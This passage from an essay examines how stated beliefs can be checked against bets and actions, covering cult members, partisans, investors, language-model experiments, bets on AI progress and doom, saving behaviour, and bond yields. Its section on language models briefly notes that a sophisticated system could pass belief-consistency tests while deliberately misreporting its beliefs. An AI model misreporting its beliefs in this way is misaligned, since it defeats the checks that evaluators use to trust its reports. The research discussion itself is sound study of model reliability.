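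The Family Radio followers might instead have doubted that the researchers would pay. Augenblick and colleagues therefore made similar offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the Second Coming but set no date for it. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modestly larger sum, whereas nearly all of the Family Radio followers took the $5 even when the alternative was $500 later. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere, and did not change with the amount of money offered.

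The choice may still have involved more than money. Augenblick and colleagues model faith as a "demand for beliefs", following Pascal's argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the reward, if he exists, is infinite. If a follower thinks that faith earns salvation, arranging to collect $500 after Judgment Day could look like dangerous doubt. A follower who privately gave the prophecy a 50% chance might therefore refuse the money, and a few hundred dollars would be far too little to reveal that uncertainty. The design solves the problem of worthless winnings, but it cannot remove whatever value people place on being faithful.

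### Paying partisans for the right answer

Supporters of an American president's party tend to give more positive answers to factual questions about the economy than its opponents do. The two groups may believe different things, or they may be answering to show support for their side. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (John Bullock and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which paying people small amounts for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. Also paying a smaller amount for answering "don't know" cut the gap by about 80%.

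Paying for "don't know" sets a minimum level of confidence for giving an answer. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 33 cents, people who care only about the money will answer only if they think they have more than a 33% chance of being right. The further fall in the gap therefore suggests that many confident partisan answers came from people who had little idea what was true.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015) obtained a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious*. Paying people for accurate answers removed about half of the partisan bias in what they reported about the economy. Appealing to people to be accurate also reduced the bias, so such appeals might help in interviews with public figures when paying them enough to matter isn't possible.

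The gap that remains after payment is not necessarily real disagreement, since some people may value the pleasure of cheering more than a dollar. Payment can also lead people to give the answer they think the researcher will mark as correct. Someone who believes the government fakes its unemployment figures will still give the official figure if that earns the payment. Payment therefore measures beliefs about how a question will be resolved, which would matter a great deal for a bet on whether a panel will declare that transformative AI has arrived.

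Much of what partisans said disappeared when about a dollar was at stake, while the Family Radio followers kept to their stated belief even when offered $500. Strong public statements about AI could be of either kind, and we can't tell which from their tone.

### Investors who barely act on their forecasts

Financial decisions outside the laboratory involve much larger sums. Stefano Giglio and colleagues, in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), repeatedly surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard and matched their answers with records of what they owned and traded. Investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but the difference was small. Those who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year had, on average, about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

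A textbook model of investment suggests a far larger response. In the model, the share of wealth that an investor should put in stocks is

(expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns).

If risk aversion is 4 and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the denominator is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. An extra percentage point of expected return should then raise the share by about 6 percentage points, roughly nine times what Giglio and colleagues observed.

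This weak response is a serious problem for anyone who infers beliefs from portfolios. Suppose one investor expects stocks to return 2% and another expects 12%. If both followed the average relationship, their portfolios would differ by only 7 percentage points. An observer who applied the textbook formula to that difference would infer that their forecasts were only about one percentage point apart, instead of 10.

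The response was larger among investors who were wealthier, more confident, more attentive to their accounts or more frequent traders. Changes in beliefs were a poor predictor of when people would trade, but they affected the direction and size of the trades people made. Inertia thus seems to explain much of the weak relationship between beliefs and behaviour, and errors in the survey answers probably made it look weaker than it was. A decision to sell is therefore better evidence of an investor's beliefs than still holding shares bought ten years ago.

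Giglio and colleagues also asked about rare disasters in the stock market. People who gave a disaster a higher probability expected lower returns. Their answers were therefore reasonably consistent with each other, even though their portfolios responded so little to their stated beliefs.

### Small stakes and distant events

Laboratory payments are small enough to limit the effect of risk aversion but, as Ramsey warned, people may not bother about trifles. In Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, a player who believed 30% and reported 50% lost an average of 10 × (0.5 − 0.3)² cents, or 0.4 cents. Such a small loss gives people a reason not to lie but little reason to spend time working out what they believe.

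Repetition helps make up for this. A player who makes 36 choices reveals a pattern even if some are mistakes. People don't make 36 independent choices about the end of civilisation, or learn from the first few how to make the rest. The closest equivalent is how a person acts in several areas of life, such as their career, savings and plans for children, each of which has its own advantages and drawbacks.

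The doomsday design also becomes weaker when the predicted date is further away. Only near-certainty could plausibly explain the followers' choices over four weeks, but over 15 years an ordinary difference in patience can account for the same choices as a belief that extinction is 30% likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 15 years, and otherwise discounts future money at 5% a year. They would want at least about $297 in 15 years in exchange for $100 today. Someone who saw no danger but discounted at about 7.5% a year would ask for the same amount.

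Laboratory experiments can measure how often statements and actions diverge when the stakes, probabilities and alternatives are clear, and we should probably not expect closer agreement in real life. Large stakes might make people think harder and act more consistently, although Vanguard's clients had large sums at stake and mostly left their money where it was. The experiments don't show how much a belief about AI should change a person's life.

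### Language models that bet against themselves

*Language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots, are convenient subjects for these experiments because an experimenter can put the same case to a model many times, in a fresh conversation each time, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems have beliefs at all. The experiments test the narrower question of whether the probability a model states helps to predict what it does.

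In November 2025, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues published results that looked discouraging in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. To find a model's probability, they either asked for a number or told it to answer only "T" or "F" and measured the probability it gave each letter. They then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet so as to maximise either its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its wealth.

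Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. To maximise expected winnings, the model should spend all its money on tickets. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should spend (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or a quarter of its money. Betting that the event will *not* happen would contradict the 70% forecast under either goal.

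No model bet on the side that its own probability favoured more than 79% of the time, and GPT models bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet, given their own probabilities, than not betting would have been. Most models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so the arithmetic does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

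Seeing the market's probability may have changed the models' estimates. A sensible forecaster who gives 70% and then sees a market probability of 60% might move to 65%. That would make the bet smaller, but only a very strange update would reverse its direction. The directions of each model's bets under the two goals were also correlated, at around 85% to 90%, so a model's last bet would probably have been a better guide to its next bet than its stated probability.

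The models were also poor at revising their probabilities. Pal and colleagues showed them part of a patient's medical record, measured the probability they gave to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They compared the second probability with the one obtained by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to the model's own earlier judgments. The typical discrepancy ranged from about 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after seeing the full record predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the earlier one. An observer comparing such a model's stated belief with its action could therefore get a different result depending on when they asked.

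Pal and colleagues found more consistency when users challenged the models' answers. A model should defend answers it is confident in more often than answers it doubts. On a scale from −1 (always the reverse of this pattern) to +1 (always fits it), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Results varied widely between sets of questions. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, meaning it was almost always more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it had been.

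Other researchers have let models decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining scores nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when mistakes carried high penalties. Their stated confidence was informative enough that a simple rule based on it would have avoided large losses, but the models mostly did not follow such a rule.

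*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports a different problem in models deciding whether to attempt tasks where failure was costly. Every model was overconfident about its chances of success. Their decisions were roughly sensible given the chances they stated, so they chose badly mainly because their forecasts were bad. Losses alone don't reveal whether a model ignored a good forecast or followed a poor one, so the stated probabilities need to be recorded too.

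### Testing a stated belief without knowing what the model wants

Betting experiments assume that the model adopts the goal in its instructions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that would work whatever the model's goal. They gave models patient records and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. The records concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and each was given 200 cases per illness, five times.

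One test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's condition. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, if those it then diagnoses with the disease have it more often than the rest, its decisions must reflect information that the 30% left out. The other test checks whether the model's choices shift consistently, as its stated probability rises, towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

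All 16 combinations of model and illness failed the information test, though most of the failures were small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5. The models did better on the direction test, where only Llama on childhood fever clearly failed. The choices clearly moved the right way in nine combinations, and in the other six the evidence was consistent with their not moving the wrong way.

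Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour on those cases is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated system could pass while deliberately misreporting. The tests also can't detect whether the reported probabilities are all too high or too low by the same factor. A model that always reported half its real probability would still pass, because its reports would contain the same information and rise in the same order. As with a human bettor, the model's behaviour can't determine the size of its belief without some assumption about its preferences.

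In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) addressed this by including the payoffs in the question. They tested nine models, including the more recent GPT-5.6, on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions per case, three about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision.

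Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, Smolin and Wilder told a model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 20%. In another version, they offered it a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, they told it that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three versions have a threshold probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, so a model that acts on a single belief should make the same choice each time.

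Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with a single number, its implicit belief. This worked well for the most capable models. Beliefs inferred from their stated probabilities predicted their decisions, and vice versa. When a model had answered two cases differently, the predictions usually put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

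Weaker models were less predictable, and the wording of a problem affected their thresholds. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently, which might be a form of risk aversion or just a reaction to the word "bet". These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in this way, and its thresholds were close to those in its instructions. This match is better evidence about the scale of the model's beliefs than Yamin and colleagues could obtain, because a model that halved its probabilities when reporting them would appear to act at half the threshold it was given.

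The contrast with the results from 2025 suggests that stated and implicit beliefs move closer together as models become more capable, though the tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder did not show the models a market price, and the points in their bets were imaginary. A model that follows instructions well may match its choices to its stated probability because the question makes the connection obvious, but it might not do so in the middle of a long task where nobody has mentioned probabilities.

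Even a capable model may not have one fixed belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had produced. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so their models may have reasoned differently the second time, which may explain some of the information missing from the stated probabilities. Similarly, Wolff and Folli's players may have drawn on different impressions when they answered and when they chose.

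## Bets and personal finances of people who expect dangerous AI soon

The terms of a bet fix its threshold probability exactly, but each bettor's belief may lie close to that threshold or far from it.

### Ordinary bets on AI progress

Remmelt, a critic of AI companies, and Marcus, an experienced trader, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is one. Remmelt gains on average if the chance of a crash is above 5,000/30,000, or 16.67%, and Marcus gains on average if it is lower.

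Remmelt also said he had roughly a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. By their own estimates, Remmelt's expected gain was $2,500 and Marcus's was $3,800. Someone who saw only the odds could have inferred that Remmelt's estimate was above 16.67% and Marcus's was below it, but not by how much.

Even that bound is uncertain for Remmelt, who treated the bet as a hedge. He planned to spend any winnings on organising communities to resist AI companies weakened by the crash, so a dollar may have been worth more to him if he won. If it was worth twice as much, the bet made sense for him at any belief above 1/11, or about 9%. The size of the stake is also a poor measure of his confidence, because Marcus had offered to bet more and Remmelt explained that he did not have a high income.

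The bet defines a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, and a quarter in which the chip designer Nvidia earns less than $8.5 billion from data centres. With less than a month left, all three companies are far above those levels, and Marcus has almost certainly won. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, a shortfall more than 12 times the bet's $1.6 billion threshold. Losing wouldn't refute Remmelt's wider view, because he thought a crash was likely by 2029 and expected it to hit investment more than subscription revenue, so it might not meet the bet's definition.

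A bet on AI progress also has to replace a vague claim with events that a judge can check. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post which gave a probability above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) They listed seven milestones:

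- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large set of exam questions
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing
- a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher at close to human speed
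- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these milestones would be met by the start of 2026, and $500 against $1,500 that no more than one would be met by the start of 2030. One person accepted each bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. AI has since passed the mathematics milestones, but the robot and car milestones were still unmet in 2025.

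The 2030 bet revealed much less about its proposers than many readers assumed. Risking $500 to win $1,500 makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of two or more milestones is below 75%. Barnett expected to lose but took the bet because the odds were generous. Anyone taking the other side had to think that chance was above 75%, so a reader could agree with the original post's 30% and still sensibly refuse. The bet was also unattractive to people who expected AGI soon because they would have to risk $1,500 for eight years to win $500, a return of under 4% a year, and money might matter less by the time they collected.

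Losing the bet also did not require Barnett to adopt the original post's view, because he had argued from the start that AI could do well on tests long before it transformed the economy. In mid-2022, after AI made rapid progress on MATH, he put his chance of winning the 2030 bet at 25%, but moved his estimate for AGI only a few years earlier. He had looked at the problems for the first time and found many of them easy.

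In December 2024, Gary Marcus (not the trader) and Miles Brundage announced a bet with more lopsided odds in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Marcus is a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from fairly ordinary ones, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases, to writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. The loser will donate to a charity the winner chooses, giving $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage.

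On the money alone, Brundage should accept the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. His acceptance would therefore suggest that he is very confident, while Marcus's suggests only that he isn't almost certain to lose. An update to the announcement includes a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men have also promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so only the choice of charity depends on the result, and their reputations may matter more to them than the money. If being proved right were worth an extra $20,000 to Brundage, and being wrong carried no extra penalty, his threshold would fall to 20/42, or about 48%.

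Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus predicted, in a forecast collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Both forecasts are now poor guides to the result, because AI has improved so much since. In August 2026, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet, made only the previous year, that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

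### Paying the pessimist first

None of these bets requires anyone to collect money after a catastrophe, but a bet on extinction would, unless the optimist paid in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) described such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

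In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn to raise more money for animal welfare. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

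In 2026, Colbourn took a similar bet with Caplan (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). He received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030. Caplan's announcement does not give the exact date Colbourn received the money, but it was between three and four years before the deadline.

Suppose a pessimist receives *X* now and owes *Y* in *T* years, in money of constant value, if the world survives. Let *p* be the pessimist's probability of doom before then, and *r* the yearly real interest rate at which they compare money now with money later. The debt is worth *Y*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today if they are sure to pay it, but they expect to pay it only with probability 1 − *p*. They gain if

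*X* > (1 − *p*) × *Y*/(1 + *r*)^*T*,

which means

*p* > 1 − (*X*/*Y*)(1 + *r*)^*T*.

Augenblick and colleagues made the Family Radio followers an offer of the same form, with a wait of only four weeks. In all three AI bets *X*/*Y* is one half, so the bound depends on the wait and the interest rate.

| Bet | Years to wait | Bound on the pessimist's belief at 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
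| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 12.9 | 35% | 6% | None |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3 to 4 | About 46% | About 40% | About 30% |

The 2017 bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. If he discounted future money at 5% a year, the bet was worthwhile for him as long as he put the probability of catastrophe above about 6%. At a discount rate of 10%, it was worthwhile even if he saw no danger. The two later bets need a higher probability to be worthwhile, because the debt doubles in under four years.

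We can infer even less from Caplan's side. We know he thinks extinction very unlikely only because he has said so. He described the first bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway. If he would otherwise have invested the money until 2030, doom would have made that investment as worthless as his claim on Yudkowsky. So even someone who thought doom 50% likely could have taken Caplan's side, if they were going to save the $100 regardless.

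### Loans, defaults and publicity

*Loans are bets on doom* objects that such a bet is just a loan. A pessimist who receives $100 from an optimist and owes $200 in ten years has borrowed at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end. Banks offer loans on similar terms, usually secured on land. If doom comes, the pessimist repays neither the bank nor the optimist, so anyone who expects doom should borrow wherever the interest rate is lowest.

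This objection matters a great deal for Colbourn's bet with Grilo, which costs him about 21% a year after inflation. His small, irregular income made a bank loan hard to get, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. A €10,000 loan would then grow to about €14,200 by the end of the bet, well below the €20,000 plus inflation that he will owe Grilo if he loses. No belief in doom can explain that choice, because doom would wipe out either debt, and otherwise the bet costs more. He had practical reasons to avoid the loan, since the interest rate could rise and he could lose his collateral if cryptocurrency prices fell. Still, the comparison suggests that he wanted something from the bet besides the money.

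By the same argument, refusing the bet doesn't show that pessimists doubt their own forecasts. Caplan remarked that in nine years nobody but Colbourn had tried to take up the bet on Yudkowsky's terms, but a person who can borrow from a bank at 8% has no financial reason to borrow from Caplan at around 20%, whatever they believe about AI.

Repayment is also uncertain, which lowers the bound. If the pessimist thinks the chance of paying the debt when it falls due is only *s*, the expected cost shrinks and the condition becomes *p* > 1 − (*X*/*sY*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. For the 2024 bet at a real rate of 5%, the bound falls from 40% to 25% if *s* is 80%, and to almost nothing if *s* is 60%. Grilo, on the other side of the bet, calculated that he needed to recover at least 60% of the promised sum, because he could have expected his money to grow at about 5% a year in global shares. He expected to recover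 90%.

Making the pessimist set aside the money they would owe defeats the purpose of the bet, which is to give them more to spend before they expect the world to end. If they must lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, they have less to spend than before. Colbourn considered using his house as security, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract, so the bet relies mainly on his reputation. Anyone who offers such a bet has to trust the pessimist to honour it, which limits how large the stakes can be.

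Colbourn was open about wanting publicity. He wanted to show that he took the danger seriously, and preferred opponents who dismissed it entirely to people who already shared some of his concern. If the attention was worth €5,000 to him on top of the €10,000 for PauseAI, the bound on his belief at 5% would fall from 40% to about 10%. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived, so he could repay the debt and still come out ahead. The best evidence of his belief is therefore his own estimate, at the time, of a roughly 50% chance that doom would spare him the repayment, and the bet makes it a little more credible that he meant it.

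Yudkowsky staked only $100, so other motives could easily have outweighed the money. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from being destroyed. That was presumably a joke, but with so little at stake, he could have made the bet for the sake of the joke.

### "Are you short the market?"

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should short the stock market as a hedge. To *short* a share is to borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, which makes a profit if the price falls. Cowen lists ten replies that he considers inadequate, including that they don't know when the world will end, that they would have no use for money afterwards, and that they can make more by buying shares in Nvidia.

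Some of these replies are better than he allows. Shorting pays only if prices fall while the pessimist can still spend the winnings, which never happens if AI kills everyone suddenly. In other scenarios, AI companies race each other because the technology is profitable, and share prices climb until shortly before the disaster. Someone who shorted the market could then be right about the danger and still go bankrupt before it arrived.

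Suppose an option costs $100 and pays $1,000 if share prices collapse within five years, so it is worth buying only if the chance of a useful payout is above 10%. An investor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in that period at 30%, but thinks prices would collapse early enough for the money to be useful in only one in five such catastrophes. Ignoring crashes with other causes, the chance of a useful payout is 6%, so the investor should not buy the option. An observer who inferred from this that the investor puts the chance of catastrophe below 10% would underestimate it by a factor of at least three.

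Cowen leaves readers to work out what is wrong with the ten replies. One possible answer is that many bad outcomes fall short of sudden extinction, and markets might panic well before the end. Money would then be useful, including for trying to prevent something worse. This is a fair point against someone who expects a slow, visible deterioration, but hedging for many years is expensive. Funds that profit from market turbulence tend to lose money in calm periods, and one lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Anyone who thinks the trouble could start at any time between 4 and 20 years from now would have to keep paying for protection throughout.

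The Nvidia reply also deserves more credit, at least as evidence of belief, because buying shares in a chip company fits an expectation that AI will soon be powerful and profitable. But the purchase is almost no evidence of whether the buyer expects to survive AI.

### Borrowing and retirement

In his 2026 post, Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Pessimists sometimes answer that they plan for the world in which they are wrong, because their savings matter only in that world. This is reasonable but incomplete, since they can enjoy money they spend today whether or not they are right. It is more useful to ask how much a given belief in doom should change a person's spending.

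Take someone who earns $50,000 a year after tax for the next ten years, has no savings, and thinks that AI may kill everyone at the end of the fifth year. They can borrow at 8% above inflation and repay five years later, by which time the debt has grown by 47%. Assume that each doubling of spending is worth the same to them and that they are not otherwise impatient. Borrowing the first dollar makes sense only if

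*p* > 1 − 1/1.08⁵ ≈ 32%.

Each extra dollar spent now is less attractive than the last, because it adds less comfort and would cause more hardship later if the world survived. With a 50% chance of doom, this person should spend about $56,000 a year for the first five years, then about $41,000 a year if the world survives.

Under the same assumptions, the chance that AI kills everyone before a person retires cuts their ratio of saving to spending by the same percentage. Someone who would save 15% of their income without this risk saves $15 for every $85 they spend. A 30% risk lowers this to $10.50 for every $85, a saving rate of 11%.

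| Chance of doom | Saving rate, if doom may come before retirement | Total borrowing, if doom may come in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | Nothing |
| 30% | 11% | Nothing |
| 50% | 8% | About $30,000 |
| 90% | 2% | About $132,000 |

Caplan's argument works against someone who claims to be 90% sure of doom within five years, but it is weak against someone who says 50% and doesn't work against someone who says 30%. An observer who doesn't know how much a person would have saved without AI could hardly distinguish a saving rate of 11% from ordinary variation between households.

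Pension rules can make saving worthwhile at even higher probabilities of doom. If an employer matches a $100 contribution, the total grows to about $649 after 30 years at 4% a year above inflation. A worker who values a dollar in retirement as much as a dollar today should refuse the match only if they put the chance of doom before then above 85%. If they discount future money by 2% a year, the threshold is still about 72%. The worker is in Caplan's position, since they pay now and collect more later if the world survives. Some American retirement accounts also allow early withdrawal of contributions or protect the money from creditors, which makes saving attractive even to people who doubt they will reach old age.

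Reports of what pessimists do are mostly anecdotes. In 2022, an AI safety researcher told an acquaintance that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Others who worry about AI say they still contribute. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer scientist who gave a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, the man avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how the man lived. If so, the man's behaviour was inconsistent with a 99% forecast, unless he cared enough about appearing normal to waste money on saving.

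Appearing normal helps people who are trying to persuade others. A campaigner who tells a minister that they have emptied their pension to pay for a farewell tour may lose the minister's attention. People who already like their lives also give up little by keeping their ordinary habits, and those whose favourite activities are cheap have little use for a large loan. CyrilB (2025) asked an online forum, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* One person who thought the threat was serious replied that they would carry on as always, because they loved their family and their job.

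Stopping pension contributions is therefore more informative than continuing them. In an invented example, 30% of people who think doom before retirement is more likely than not stop contributing, compared with 5% of everyone else. Stopping then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of that belief. Continuing has a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which should barely change an observer's mind. Stopping would remain more informative with any other percentages, as long as most people in both groups keep contributing.

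Some people give up more money through their career choices. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an engineer who had left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety described the lost income as "a bet against the universe". The engineer also offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, which makes sense only at a probability above 91%. The lost salary was presumably far larger than either sum, but it is weaker evidence of the engineer's timelines. A person who thinks their work could help prevent a catastrophe might give up a great deal of income even at a probability of 5%, and they may also prefer the work.

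### Fear and saving in surveys

Surveys can cover many more people than anecdotes, but they usually cover less extreme fears. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used a survey of American household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. The proportion of workers who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21% between the two surveys. After adjusting for income, recent saving and many other characteristics, the paper found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less.

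Economists would usually predict that people who expect to lose their income will save more while they still can, which is called precautionary saving. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler suggest that the worried workers may have expected to save less because they were already short of money or expected to be soon. In 2025, 35% of workers whose purchasing power had fallen expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same as before. Adjusting for this made the estimated effect of AI fears slightly smaller and less precise.

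The survey also treated investing separately from saving, so a worker who planned to move money from a bank account into shares could have reported a lower saving rate. And it recorded plans, which people do not always carry out. AI fears can go together with lower saving for reasons unrelated to extinction, so the 8 points are not evidence that workers expect the world to end.

The closest precedent for fear of AI doom is fear of nuclear war. The economist Joel Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found that Americans saved less when the threat was greater. The effect was large in all his tests, though he did not consider them conclusive. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) reasoned that a greater threat shortens the future people expect to have, which makes them less willing to put off spending. One of his measures of the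 threat was the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists set closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. The clock records the scientists' opinion, so it measures savers' fears only indirectly. Saving also changes over the years for many other reasons.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* combined Gallup surveys with saving rates in 20 wealthy countries from 1981 to 1984. After adjusting for other influences, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower with a 10% increase in the share of the population that thought a world war was likely.

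That is too large for the fearful people to have caused alone. If a tenth of a country's people had been saving 15% of their income and stopped, the national rate would have fallen by only 1.5 points. To account for all 4.1 points, they would have had to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Perhaps fear also reduced saving among people who told Gallup that war was unlikely. It seems at least as plausible that the more fearful countries saved less for other reasons that the adjustments missed.

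Evidence on individuals avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* analysed American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings rather than adding to them, and they planned less future saving relative to their current saving. The relationship remained when the analysis adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is better evidence that fear of catastrophe affects saving, although an anxious or impatient temperament could still partly explain both the fear and the lower saving.

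Results about nuclear war may not carry over to AI. Many people who fear AI also think it could bring enormous wealth or put them out of work, whereas few people in the 1980s thought nuclear war could bring wealth. Expecting doom or wealth is a reason to save less, while expecting unemployment is a reason to save more. Household saving would therefore be a poor measure of belief in AI doom even if people responded to all three expectations as economists assume. Slemrod suggested in 1982 that fear of war might also affect asset prices and the difference between short-term and long-term interest rates, which reflect the decisions of many savers.

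## What bond markets imply about transformative AI

Interest rates depend partly on how much people want to save. If investors in general expected AI to make them rich or kill them, they would save less, and borrowers would have to pay higher rates. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates are therefore the best outside evidence on AI timelines, though they advised readers to weigh them alongside other evidence.

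Real interest rates are fairly easy to observe. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so the yield on TIPS is a return on top of inflation. When investors sell a bond, its price falls and its yield rises.

### Why wealth and extinction should both raise rates

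An investor who expects AI to make everyone ten times richer by 2040 has less reason to save, because the money would matter less to them then than it does now. An investor who expects to be dead by 2040 has even less reason to save. Either expectation makes people less willing to lend, so the real interest rate rises until enough of them will. An observer can therefore use real rates to look for expectations of transformative AI without knowing whether investors expect it to go well or badly. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise or lower their prices.

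A standard equation for the real rate is

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*Tσ*².

- *ρ* is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future for its own sake.
- *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, or of any other event after which money no longer matters.
- *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption.
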